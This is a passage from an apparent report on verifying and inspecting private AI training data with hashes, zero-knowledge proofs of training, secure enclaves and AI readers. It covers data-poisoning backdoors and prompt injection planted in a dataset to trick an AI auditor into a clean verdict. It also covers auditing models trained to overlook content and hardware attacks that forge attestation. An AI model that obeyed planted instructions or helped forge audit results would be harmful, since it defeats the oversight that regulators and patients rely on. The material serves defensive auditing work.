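To make the data searchable, the checking program slides a window along each example, perhaps 32 tokens at a time, and calculates a hash at every position. If the tokens in the window have the numbers *x*₁ to *x*_L, the hash is the remainder when

*x*₁*a*^(L−1) + *x*₂*a*^(L−2) + … + *x*_L

is divided by a large prime number, *p*. With a window of three tokens numbered 4, 7 and 2, and with *a* = 10 and *p* = 97, the sum is 472 and the remainder is 84. To move the window along by one token, the program drops one term and adds another, so the calculation is fast.

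An auditor with a suspect passage can check whether it was in the declared data by calculating its hashes and searching the record for them. For a single document, this is far more reliable than membership inference. But the search finds only identical sequences of tokens, so it would miss a paraphrase or a translation.

The search also creates a privacy problem, because anyone who has the record and a copy of a patient's notes could find out whether the notes were in the training data. These hashes are also built for speed rather than secrecy, so a hospital network should give them only to an auditor.

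#### Tests and costs

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They also tried to alter a trained 100-million-parameter model without changing its sketch, but the sketch exposed every attempt they report.

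The auditor needs both the model's initial parameters and the finished model, and a company that keeps its model secret may refuse to hand them over. Liu and Sharma also make no claims about how the initial parameters were produced. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model could therefore account for the data it used in fine-tuning, but not for the data used to train the public model.

### How much random replay catches

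The chance of detection follows the same formula as for random checks on differentially private training. If the checking program repeats 1 per cent of steps, the chance of catching at least one of *k* undeclared steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. The last column of the table gives the share of steps that the program would need to repeat for a 92 per cent chance in each case.

| Steps with undeclared data | Chance of detection if 1% of steps are repeated | Share to repeat for a 92% chance |
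|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 22% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 250 | 92% | 1% |

All 250 poisoned documents could fit into a single training step, since each step of VaultGemma's training used about 518,000 sequences. It is unclear whether a backdoor would survive if the model saw all the poisoned documents at once, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of theirs. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of harmful amounts of added data, but they spread those data evenly over the training run. An auditor worried about a concentrated attack should ask for a higher replay rate and accept the extra computation.

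The calculation assumes that the program detects every bad step it repeats. Liu and Sharma's proof supports this for cheating that alters the optimiser's state, as extra data normally would. The proven protection is much weaker against a developer who edits the parameters directly and leaves that state unchanged, because the program compares the sketch and only one randomly chosen parameter when it repeats a step. The evidence that the system catches such edits comes mainly from experiments.

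#### Trusting the checking program

The checking program stores its secrets on a machine that the developer controls, so Liu and Sharma obfuscate it, scrambling its code to make it hard to understand or alter. They assume the developer cannot extract the program's secrets or imitate it, but the program has not had a professional security audit. In a small test, they gave an AI agent the software and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. It had not succeeded after eight hours.

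That is weak evidence that the program would withstand a developer with months to work on it and a strong motive to break it. A developer that broke the program once could probably forge as many records as it liked. Liu and Sharma's design can use a zero-knowledge proof instead of scrambled code, but the proof would be slower. The developer could also run the checking program in a secure enclave, if the auditor trusts the chip maker.

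### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the auditor does not have to trust any program on the developer's machines. The developer translates each training step into equations and proves that the committed data and the model's parameters satisfy them. The proof covers every step, so the developer gains nothing by concentrating undeclared data in a few steps.

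*zkDL* (2023) presents the first such system for deep learning. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes another, Kaizen, which proves that a developer trained a committed model on a committed dataset and does not require the number of training steps in advance. More recent systems handle much larger models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. A November 2026 review by Xia and colleagues reports the resources needed to run one of these, VeriLoRA, and zkLLMPoT, which proves how well a finished model performs on inputs chosen by the auditor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds proofs about the sources of the data. A network of hospitals might use these to show that no hospital supplied more than an agreed share of the examples.

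| System | What the developer proves | Model size, in parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | Full training steps | About 10 million | Under 1 second per step |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning steps | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning steps and data quotas | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | Performance on the auditor's inputs | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

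The researchers used different hardware and security settings, so the times are only roughly comparable. At VeriLoRA's slowest speed, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take one processor about 69 hours, which is practical for a hospital network with a good reason to do it. But proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. If the same ratio applied to training a large model from scratch, proving a month of training would take about 83 years on the same hardware.

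Memory is another obstacle. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and that the work fits on one processor only because the software goes through the model one layer at a time. By contrast, checking a finished proof usually takes seconds at most.

A developer can prove something about the finished model instead of proving every training step, but this gives the auditor weaker evidence about which data were used. The computation zkLLMPoT needs does not depend on the length of the training run, but a model can perform well on the auditor's inputs regardless of what else it was trained on. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the proof on how close the model is to the best possible one for the committed data. This probably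 suits simple models better than large neural networks, which can fit the same data almost equally well in many ways, with or without a backdoor.

Most of these systems hide the data and the parameters but not the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the method is part of what the auditor checks, and that companies often treat it as a trade secret. The proofs also use simplified arithmetic that differs slightly from that of AI processors, so a developer that trains in the ordinary way cannot prove exactly what it did.

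### A design for the largest models

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that these obstacles come from the approach taken so far, not from zero-knowledge proofs themselves. Their paper is a blueprint, and they estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away.

In one design, the developer commits to its dataset, initial parameters and training procedure, and keeps the procedure secret. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while devices called network taps record hashes of the messages that pass between its computers. The auditor then picks random steps, and the developer repeats them and proves that selected numbers match both sets of hashes. Without the taps, a developer could invent a complete, consistent record of training that never happened.

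The auditor checks only a sample of the numbers in each calculation. If at least 1 per cent are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses them all about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If only 0.01 per cent are wrong, the same sample misses them all 63 per cent of the time.

Peigné and colleagues estimate, based on several assumptions, that the design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable.

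- The developer can make a large cluster of processors give identical results every time, down to the last digit. Some common ways of dividing a model between processors do not yet allow this at an acceptable speed.
- Someone can build taps that keep up with the traffic, and can work out which calculation each message belongs to.
- The developer can prove backpropagation in the processors' own arithmetic. Peigné and colleagues consider this the riskiest step and would have to redesign the system if it proved impossible. Systems such as VeriLoRA have managed it only in simplified arithmetic.
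- The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, and trains from scratch in one data centre.

The last assumption excludes many leading models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. OpenAI traced its models' goblin habit to a reward signal, so the current design would not have covered the cause.

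The developer could also prove something about the content of its data by opening a random sample inside the proof, running a public classifier on it and showing that the classifier flagged less than an agreed share. This could detect a widespread problem but not a few hundred poisoned documents. If the classifier flagged nothing in a sample of 10,000 documents, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that it would flag less than about 0.03 per cent of the dataset. A dataset of 260 million documents could still contain about 78,000 that the classifier would flag.

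### Records from chips and network cables

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the auditor. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for a secure facility to examine.

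If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, which is enough to reveal a large hidden training run. But 250 poisoned documents among 260 million are only about 0.0001 per cent of the total, so the same number of challenges would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. The taps would also miss synthetic documents that a model writes inside the data centre, because these never cross the boundary.

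This system depends on guards and inspections as well as cryptography. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working draft about agreements between rival states, requires someone to control who enters the building and make sure that no cable bypasses the taps. Only hashes leave the site. An auditor of a single company could probably take less strict precautions, but would still need to know that the taps capture all the traffic.

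Chips could also record how much computation they perform. An auditor could compare the total with what the declared dataset should have required, and a large excess would suggest undeclared training. The excess would not show what the extra data were, and a few hundred extra documents would add too little computation to notice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 kinds of hardware control and places on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. He cites an estimate that chip-based controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

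A related proposal, *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, would let a data centre show that it is not training a frontier model. This could help enforce a limit on AI development, but it gives no information about the data used to train an existing model.

### A valid proof can cover bad data

Like Arc's consistency check, a proof of training does not show whether a file's contents are correct. If a hospital commits to 10,000 scans and 50 of them are mislabeled, a proof that the network was trained on those 10,000 scans can still be valid.

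Such a proof is most useful once someone suspects a problem with the data. If the hospital discovers the 50 bad labels two years later, the auditor can prove that they went into the model, and the hospital cannot quietly replace them with good ones. A network that keeps these records can investigate faster and more reliably, but someone still has to look for poisoned data.

Testing the finished model under encryption can also mislead an auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes in which a developer proves that a secret model meets a standard, such as a minimum accuracy. It shows that a dishonest developer could certify a model as more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit data when it was less than 30 per cent accurate on fresh samples of the same kind. The proofs were valid, but they covered only the model's behaviour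 on one fixed set of examples.

To fix this, Luck and colleagues wrote stricter security definitions, designed to make a certificate reflect how the model will behave after the audit. They also give a general template for certification protocols and prove that it meets those definitions. An auditor given a certificate should ask whether the scheme meets such a definition, who chose the test data, and when. It is safer to draw new test examples after the developer has committed to the model.

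### When harm is a matter of judgement

A developer can prove in zero knowledge that a particular classifier did not flag a document, because the classifier is a program with fixed steps. But whether the document is harmful may depend on a person's judgment, which nobody can write as equations.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies claims of this kind. It uses "oracle" to mean any outside source of answers, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. In one example, an AI system uses an employee's medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that a physician would agree, but should not see the records. The paper proves that no general method can provide such assurance in zero knowledge, even if the checker does a great deal of extra work.

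The proof uses a huge table of random zeros and ones that only the oracle can read. The developer claims to know a row that contains only zeros and wants to keep secret which row it is. A dishonest developer could pick any row and pretend the oracle had answered "zero" every time, and its messages would look just like an honest developer's. The checker can tell the difference only by asking the oracle about that row, which it can't do without knowing which row it is.

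Similarly, a regulator who wants to confirm that a reviewer judged a secret training document harmless would have to ask the reviewer about it, which requires having the document. Some such checks may still be possible, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every oracle, and its proof relies on random answers, whereas human judgements follow patterns. But a developer that claims to have a zero-knowledge proof of "no harmful content" must either have replaced human judgement with a fixed program or be relying on someone's word.

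The problem disappears if the oracle signs its answers. It returns each answer *a* with a digital signature σ that covers both *a* and the question *q*. The developer can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers that support its claim, and the regulator does not need to ask the oracle anything. Apart from trust in the signer, this requires only a standard assumption about hash functions.

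A hospital network could use signed verdicts to let a regulator check its labels. The network would commit to its scans with a Merkle tree, and the regulator would choose a random sample. A radiologist would compare each sampled scan with its label and sign a verdict. The network would then prove, without showing the regulator any scans, that every scan in the sample came from the committed dataset and had a signed verdict of "correct".

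This method limits how many people read private data, but the radiologist still sees it. The regulator also has to trust the radiologist to judge honestly and to protect the signing key. A radiologist on the hospital's staff would intrude least on patients' privacy, but may be covering for a colleague. An outside radiologist would be more independent, but would be another stranger looking at patients' records.

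A signature shows who made a judgement, but the judgement may still be wrong. To detect content that shapes a model's values, the reviewer would also have to answer questions about the whole collection, such as which themes recur unusually often, and sign the answers.

Chiesa and colleagues point out that the signer can be trusted hardware that runs a model and signs its answers, so an AI monitor could examine private documents without anyone reading them. Such a monitor could read the whole training set of a large language model, which no person could do.

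## Inspecting private data inside a secure enclave

In a secure enclave, almost any ordinary program, including an AI model, can read private records that the machine's owner cannot see. This avoids most of the slowness of encrypted computation and zero-knowledge proofs, but the auditor and the data's owner both have to trust the company that made the chip.

### The procedure, step by step

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describe how to test a secret model without showing it to the tester. An auditor can adapt these procedures to a secret dataset. For example, a regulator might want to know whether a hospital supplied mislabelled scans to a shared cancer model, when the hospital does not want outsiders to see the scans.

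1. The two sides agree on an inspection program. Both read its source code, especially the part that limits what it can output. Each side relies on its own reviewers, and a mistake may never show, because the hardware runs a leaky program as faithfully as a good one.
2. They measure the program, which means hashing everything that will run in the enclave, from the firmware and operating system upwards. If anyone can rebuild the software from its source and get the same hash, a single honest person who gets a different one can expose a substitution.
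3. Someone starts the enclave, often on a rented cloud machine. The chip creates a new key to encrypt the memory, and the enclave's software creates a key pair for receiving data. The host can switch the machine off, which both sides would notice.
4. Each side obtains an attestation report and compares the measurement in it with the expected hash. Both have to trust the chip maker. The wrong program would produce a mismatch, but a report forged with a stolen signing key would look genuine.
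5. The hospital encrypts the scans so that only the enclave can read them. The program checks them against the commitment that the hospital made before training, and an altered scan fails the check. If the hospital made no commitment, it could supply a cleaner set without anyone noticing.
6. The program examines the scans. Both sides rely on the program and the chip. A crash is visible, but a leak through the timing of the computation is not.
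7. The enclave signs a limited result, such as the number of suspicious labels, together with the hashes of the program and the data, and publishes it. Anyone who alters the result invalidates the signature.
8. The enclave shuts down and the chip discards the memory key, which makes any leftover encrypted data useless. There would be no sign if the program had already sent a copy elsewhere, so the reviewers have to rule that out in the first step.

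Before the program reads anything, the regulator should also publish a record that the inspection has begun. Otherwise, a hospital or host that fears the result could stop the run, blame a fault, and leave no trace of the attempt.

### How remote attestation works

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write an attestation report in simplified form as

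σ = Sign_*sk*(Hash(*code*), *nonce*).

The hardware keeps the key *sk* secret, and the nonce is a random number that the regulator has just chosen. The regulator checks that the chip maker's certificates authenticate the key, that the hash matches the agreed program, and that the nonce is the one it chose. Without the nonce, a host could run the agreed program once, save the report, and present it again after switching to a different program.

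The report should also include the public key that the enclave created when it started. Otherwise the host could show the hospital a genuine report from one machine and send the scans to another. If the hospital encrypts the scans with the key in the report, only the enclave that produced the report can read them.

The hash describes the software as it was at the start. If an administrator could log in later and change the software, the report would be worthless, so the measured software has to disable remote login and restrict what the program can send out. The chip's lowest-level software is closed source, and outsiders cannot rebuild it. But the regulator can see which security version the chip is running and refuse a machine that lacks recent fixes.

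*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that score grant applications, and points out that attestation cannot certify that the model made a good decision. Similarly, a valid report on the hospital's scans would prove that the agreed program examined them, but the program might still be bad at recognising wrong labels.

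### Prototypes

Schnabl and colleagues built their system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to run three standard tests, with 500 prompts each, on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They had to compress the model because the enclave had little memory and no graphics processor.

| | In the enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
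| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Most of the difference from the last column came from running without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor matches the middle column. At the same prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics processors that support enclaves.

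In their design, the enclave also publishes the audit result and the model's hash in a public log, and a user can then get an attestation that the model answering a question is the audited one.

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in Microsoft's cloud. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the participants' own account by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the parties wrote, approved and ran the test on a joint call in 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files and compute the result.

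The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had anything confidential to protect. It was useful mainly as practice in how two organisations agree on a program.

A pilot with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models without seeing its parameters, using prompts that Google could not see. One set of prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another set, about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

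Google did not want to reveal all of its code either. The software lets a party black out sections of its program if those sections use only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. But Trask and colleagues could not fit all of Gemini's code into this scheme, so some of it ran without inspection or restriction. AVERI, one of the evaluators, knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

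The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the general design requires. This was probably acceptable for keeping test questions secret, but a regulator who suspected Google of hiding something would need the uninspected code removed and the attestation verified by someone other than Google.

### Has anyone inspected a training corpus this way?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an auditor inspecting a real private training corpus inside an enclave. The pilots tested models, not training data. Trask and colleagues also mention MedPerf, a platform that has tested encrypted medical-imaging models in an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) comes closer. It describes AFTUNE, a system that uses enclaves to let a customer check that a company fine-tuned a model on the dataset the customer supplied. But the customer already has that dataset, so AFTUNE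 is used to verify which data the company used, not to find out what they contain.

For simple searches, the size of the data is not the main obstacle. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens, which would take up about a terabyte as plain text. A keyword scan reading one gigabyte per second would finish in about 17 minutes. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay enclave evaluations more than computing does, and a developer has more to lose from an inspection of its training data than from a safety test.

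Inspecting data also requires tighter limits on output than testing a model does. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff could read the model's answers in full, but an inspection program that printed suspicious records in full would expose the private data the enclave is meant to protect.

### Checking data while a model trains

Enclaves can restore the checks that secure aggregation removes. A program in an enclave could read every client's update, take the median, and release only the result. It could also compare the labels of individual scans if the clients uploaded the scans rather than only their updates.

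Google already processes private data in enclaves at scale. In March 2025, it introduced what it calls confidential federated analytics (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). Daly and colleagues explain that in Google's keyboard training, the encryption on each phone's data also ties the data to a policy listing which programs may process it. A service that itself runs in an enclave manages the encryption keys.

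One of the permitted programs could check for poisoned data, although it is unclear whether Google runs one that does. Phones attach the policy when they upload the data, so the policy has to allow for such a check in advance. An auditor who hears of a new kind of attack a month later could not examine the data already collected unless the policy allowed for it.

A poison check can also conflict with differential privacy. If a program discards records that look unusual, one person's record can affect whether the program keeps another's, and the privacy calculation has to account for that. Reporting which phone sent the bad data would reveal something about one person, which differential privacy is meant to prevent. A hospital network can promise to protect each patient and still let the program name the hospital that sent bad data.

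Training a large model inside enclaves also depends on the hardware. Ge and colleagues write that NVIDIA's older A100 does not support enclaves. The H100 and H200 do, but they must pass data through an encrypted holding area on the way in and out, which slows training substantially. Only the most recent generation, such as the B200, avoids this.

NVIDIA puts the H100's overhead at under 5 per cent, a figure that OpenMined and Google both cite. The two accounts are compatible if the overhead depends on how much data moves. A model answering questions on one processor computes mostly inside the chip, while training across many processors moves data constantly. An H100 is therefore probably good enough for inspecting data, but training a large model under protection requires newer chips. Developers with older chips can have an enclave on an ordinary processor spot-check the training, as in the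 scheme for certifying differential privacy.

### An AI model as the reader

A keyword scan or statistical test finds only what its designer thought to look for. An AI model in the enclave could also recognise a paraphrase, detect that thousands of documents describe the same fictitious assistant, or check whether a radiology report matches a diagnosis. Running such a model with cryptography alone is too slow, taking hundreds of seconds per token according to Duddu and He.

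Google already uses such a reader, though for market research rather than auditing. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a Gemma model in an enclave that analyses how people use the Recorder app on Pixel phones. According to slides published in 2026 by USENIX, a computing association, the system runs a four-billion-parameter model on ordinary processors and handles up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. A corpus of 260 million documents would take about 2,600 such batches. The slides describe models above 20 billion parameters as a significant challenge, so this system cannot yet use the best readers.

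Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, designed a reader specifically for audits. The data owner sends the enclave a signed list of file hashes. The auditor then asks questions, and the AI model looks through the files and answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible answers, each question reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, which is too little to copy out a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a dataset.

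The answer to a single question, such as "Does this person's file mention HIV?", is enough to harm a patient. Limiting the number of questions therefore protects a company's trade secrets much better than it protects individuals, so a hospital should also approve each question before the model answers it. Rowstron suggests this as an easy extension.

#### How often the reader errs

Rowstron tested the reader on 21 public software projects by asking whether each one implemented a given research paper. When he supplied the wrong paper, the reader correctly detected the mismatch in all 21 cases. When he supplied the right paper, it gave unexpected answers for three projects, but he checked those answers and judged them correct. One of the projects contained little more than empty files.

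The reader was less consistent on matters of judgement. Three of the questions, about whether the code was complete, well made and cryptographically sound, did not depend on the paper. The code was the same in both runs, yet 18 of the 63 answers to these questions (29 per cent) changed. Rowstron considers these borderline cases, but in one of them the reader first called the empty project complete. In another project, it reported insecure home-made cryptography that a second AI tool could not find.

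The test also left out the conditions that would make an audit hard. Rowstron simulated the enclave and used a Gemini model on Google's servers, so Google could read the private files in a real audit run this way. The projects were at most 26 megabytes, and the longest audit took 85 minutes. A terabyte of training data is about 40,000 times larger than the largest project. The auditing model would have to search that much data instead of reading it all, and a search finds poisoned documents only if its queries happen to match what they contain.

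A one-word verdict makes errors difficult to catch. If the reader answers "true" to "Does this dataset contain poisoned documents?", the auditor does not know whether the reader found 250 poisoned documents or misread a single harmless one. The AI monitor in Lamerton and Roger's experiments gave about 2 per cent of innocent conversations its top rating, so on a large corpus the answer would always be "true". The answer is more useful if the program reports a count and someone already allowed to read the data reviews a sample of the flagged records. The auditor could also hide known bad examples among the records and see how many the reader finds.

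#### When the data talk to the reader

A dishonest owner could obtain a clean verdict through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in the dataset for the AI model that reads it. Rowstron accepts that his system cannot prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of everything the model read. The owner also has to commit to all the files beforehand, so they cannot add instructions in response to a question.

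This record deters cheating only if someone can open it. In Rowstron's design, the full record is encrypted so that only the data's owner can read it, and the auditor has to persuade the owner or a court to release it. An auditor should agree in the contract who may open the record and when. The owner also runs the reader's search tool. If the owner leaves a file out of the search results, the reader can notice only by later asking for that file.

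Bicakci recommends cleaning documents before the model reads them, by removing invisible text and control characters and recording what was removed. This works for grant applications, where hidden text has no legitimate purpose. But in a poisoning investigation the hidden text may be the poison, so the inspection program should scan the original files separately and let the AI model read the cleaned copies.

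#### Choosing a reader that both sides trust

A developer that supplies the reader could train it to overlook certain content, and the tests of models with hidden behaviours suggest that an auditor might not find out. If the auditor supplies the reader, it might leak private data through its answers. Duddu and He found that a model running in an enclave can still reveal private inputs in its answers. They train the model to avoid repeating sensitive text and add a monitor that rewrites answers that paraphrase it. Limiting the reader to four words is a simpler precaution.

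An openly available model is the most practical compromise because both sides can test it beforehand and the attestation can include its hash. If they cannot agree on one, they can run two readers, publish both verdicts, and have a human review any disagreements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider mutually trusted AI evaluators very useful for agreements between states, but say that such evaluators depend on favourable developments in AI. A regulator examining a hospital faces less capable opponents than a state would, but still needs to measure the reader's errors on data like the hospital's.

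### Attacks on enclave hardware

Researchers keep finding ways to get past the hardware protections. Schnabl and colleagues cite three attacks. The latest, BadRAM, presented in 2025, broke attestation on AMD's servers, so a machine could produce a valid attestation for software that someone had altered. AMD issued firmware updates.

Two attacks published in autumn 2025 matter more to auditors. Battering RAM broke the protection of Intel and AMD enclaves with a device that cost about $50. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that sign attestation reports on recent Intel and AMD servers. Someone with such a key can produce a valid-looking report for any program. TEE.fail showed that the extracted keys also undermine attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors.

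Both attacks require physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for customers of a large cloud company, which has guards at its data centres and whose business would suffer from a scandal. But the enclave gives an auditor little assurance if the company being audited has physical access to the server.

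AMD's enclaves have also had flaws that a dishonest host could exploit through software alone. RMPocalypse, from ETH Zurich in October 2025, and StackWarp, from the German research centre CISPA in January 2026, both defeated protections against the host, and AMD has released fixes. An auditor can refuse any machine whose attestation shows a version older than the fixes, but this doesn't protect against flaws that haven't been published.

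Side channels are indirect leaks, for example through how long a computation takes. A host that measures how quickly an AI reader produces each token may be able to infer something about the text being read. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes. This hides the timing from the auditor, but not from a host that can watch the processor. Duddu and He exclude side channels from their security claims.

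When an attack is published, an auditor should also reconsider earlier results. A report is still good evidence if it was entered in a public log before anyone could have extracted the chip's key. If the developer kept the report private and produced it two years later, the auditor can't rely on it, because the developer could have forged it in the meantime.

### When the party under audit owns the machines

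Trask and colleagues state the basic assumption that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. This assumption is weaker when one company has several of these roles. Amazon both designs and hosts the Nitro Enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used. Google says it has hardened its own AI chips against physical theft of data, but if Google trained a model on those chips, an auditor of that model would be relying on Google as developer, cloud provider and chip maker.

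A machine's owner could gain more by breaking the enclave when it holds someone else's data. A developer that inspects its own corpus on its own machines would learn nothing new by reading the enclave's memory, except perhaps the auditor's secret tests. The danger is that the developer could forge a clean verdict. A company that owns and runs a hospital network's server could also read every patient's scans.

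A developer that hosts the enclave could extract a chip's keys and use them to forge the inspection's result. If the auditor hosts it instead, the auditor could use the same attacks to extract the data. The best host is usually a cloud provider with no stake in the result. If the data cannot leave the developer's premises, the auditor can list the chips in advance, choose one at random just before the inspection, and accept a report only from that chip. A developer that had extracted the keys of 5 chips out of 100 would then have a 5 per cent chance of being able to forge the result.

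Running the inspection on two manufacturers' hardware makes forgery harder, but Schnabl and colleagues note that it also increases the risk of a leak, because a single broken enclave is enough to expose the data. Suppose each kind of enclave has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the other. Forging both results would require breaking both enclaves, so the chance of forgery falls from 5 to 0.25 per cent, while the chance of a leak rises from 5 to 9.75 per cent. The added protection against forgery is worth the greater risk of a leak if the data is a developer's corpus of public web pages, but not if it is patients' scans.

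Physical precautions can make up for some of the hardware's weakness. Ansari argues that oversight hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves visible traces, because nobody can make it completely tamper-proof. He compares this with the seals and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. For a hospital or an ordinary company, a sealed server, a camera and occasional inspections would make an attack risky enough to deter most people. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state, so a government inspecting another government's training data should not rely on attestation without inspectors on site.

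## Structured transparency: answering agreed questions about private data

An enclave can enforce an agreement about what a program may do with private records, but people must first agree on which questions the auditor may ask, who checks the answers, and who can refuse. Structured transparency is a framework for making these decisions, and it describes old practices as well as new software. Trask and colleagues cite the secret ballot, which produces a public total without exposing anyone's vote, and the sniffer dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

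Suppose a company has trained a medical chatbot on private messages from 200,000 patients, one message each. A regulator suspects that somebody opened fake patient accounts to plant a phrase that triggers bad advice. The regulator wants to know how many messages contain the phrase.

### Why the company should not just hand over the messages

Trask and colleagues describe three problems with sharing information, including the copy problem and the bundling problem. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can reuse it or pass it on, and only the law or their own scruples can stop them. The bundling problem is that one fact is hard to separate from others. A driver's licence shows a barman the holder's address when he only needs to know that the holder is an adult, but a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Similarly, the regulator may need to see the text around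 a suspicious phrase, including the patient's symptoms, to judge whether the message is genuine.

Hiring a trusted inspector to read every message leads to the recursive oversight problem. The inspector could also misuse the messages, so somebody has to watch the inspector, and somebody else has to watch that person.

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) add the edit problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Whoever stores information can change it before sending it, and the recipient cannot tell. This may be the most serious problem in a poisoning investigation, because the company under suspicion holds the evidence.

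### Five components of an audit

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance. In the comparison with a letter, input verification is the signature, output verification is a wax seal, and flow governance is a safe that only the recipient can open. The table applies the five components to the regulator's question.

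| Component | What it means here | What can supply it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | A program searches the messages, but the regulator cannot read them | Secure enclave or multi-party computation | The regulator's staff end up with a copy |
| Output privacy | The answer reveals almost nothing about any one patient | Differential privacy | A question about a rare phrase exposes the patient who wrote it |
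| Input verification | The messages are the ones that trained the chatbot | Commitment before training, with proof of training | The company searches a cleaned copy |
| Output verification | The agreed program produced the answer | Remote attestation or a zero-knowledge proof | The company makes up a number |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the question or the rules alone | Keys split between several parties | One party blocks every question, or asks anything it likes |

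Trask and colleagues write that privacy "exists in tension with verification". The company could protect the messages perfectly by never letting anyone search them, and the regulator could check everything by reading them all. Cryptography reduces this conflict but has drawbacks.

Verification is necessary when investigating data poisoning, because investigators have to assume that someone has a reason to falsify the data. Designers may still be tempted to leave it out. Trask and colleagues consider it probably unnecessary in an example about household electricity meters, because nobody has a reason to falsify that data.

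### How PySyft handles a question

PySyft is free software from OpenMined that lets an auditor send programs to the owner of a private dataset. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes the simplest version of the procedure.

1. The owner loads the private data onto its own server, together with mock data, which have the same structure but invented values.
2. The auditor downloads the mock data, writes a program to answer the question, and tests it on them.
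3. The auditor submits the program with a request to run it on one specified dataset.
4. The owner reads the program and runs it on the mock data. If anything looks wrong, the two sides discuss changes.
5. The owner runs the program on the real data and looks at the result.
6. If the owner approves, it releases the result, and the auditor downloads it.

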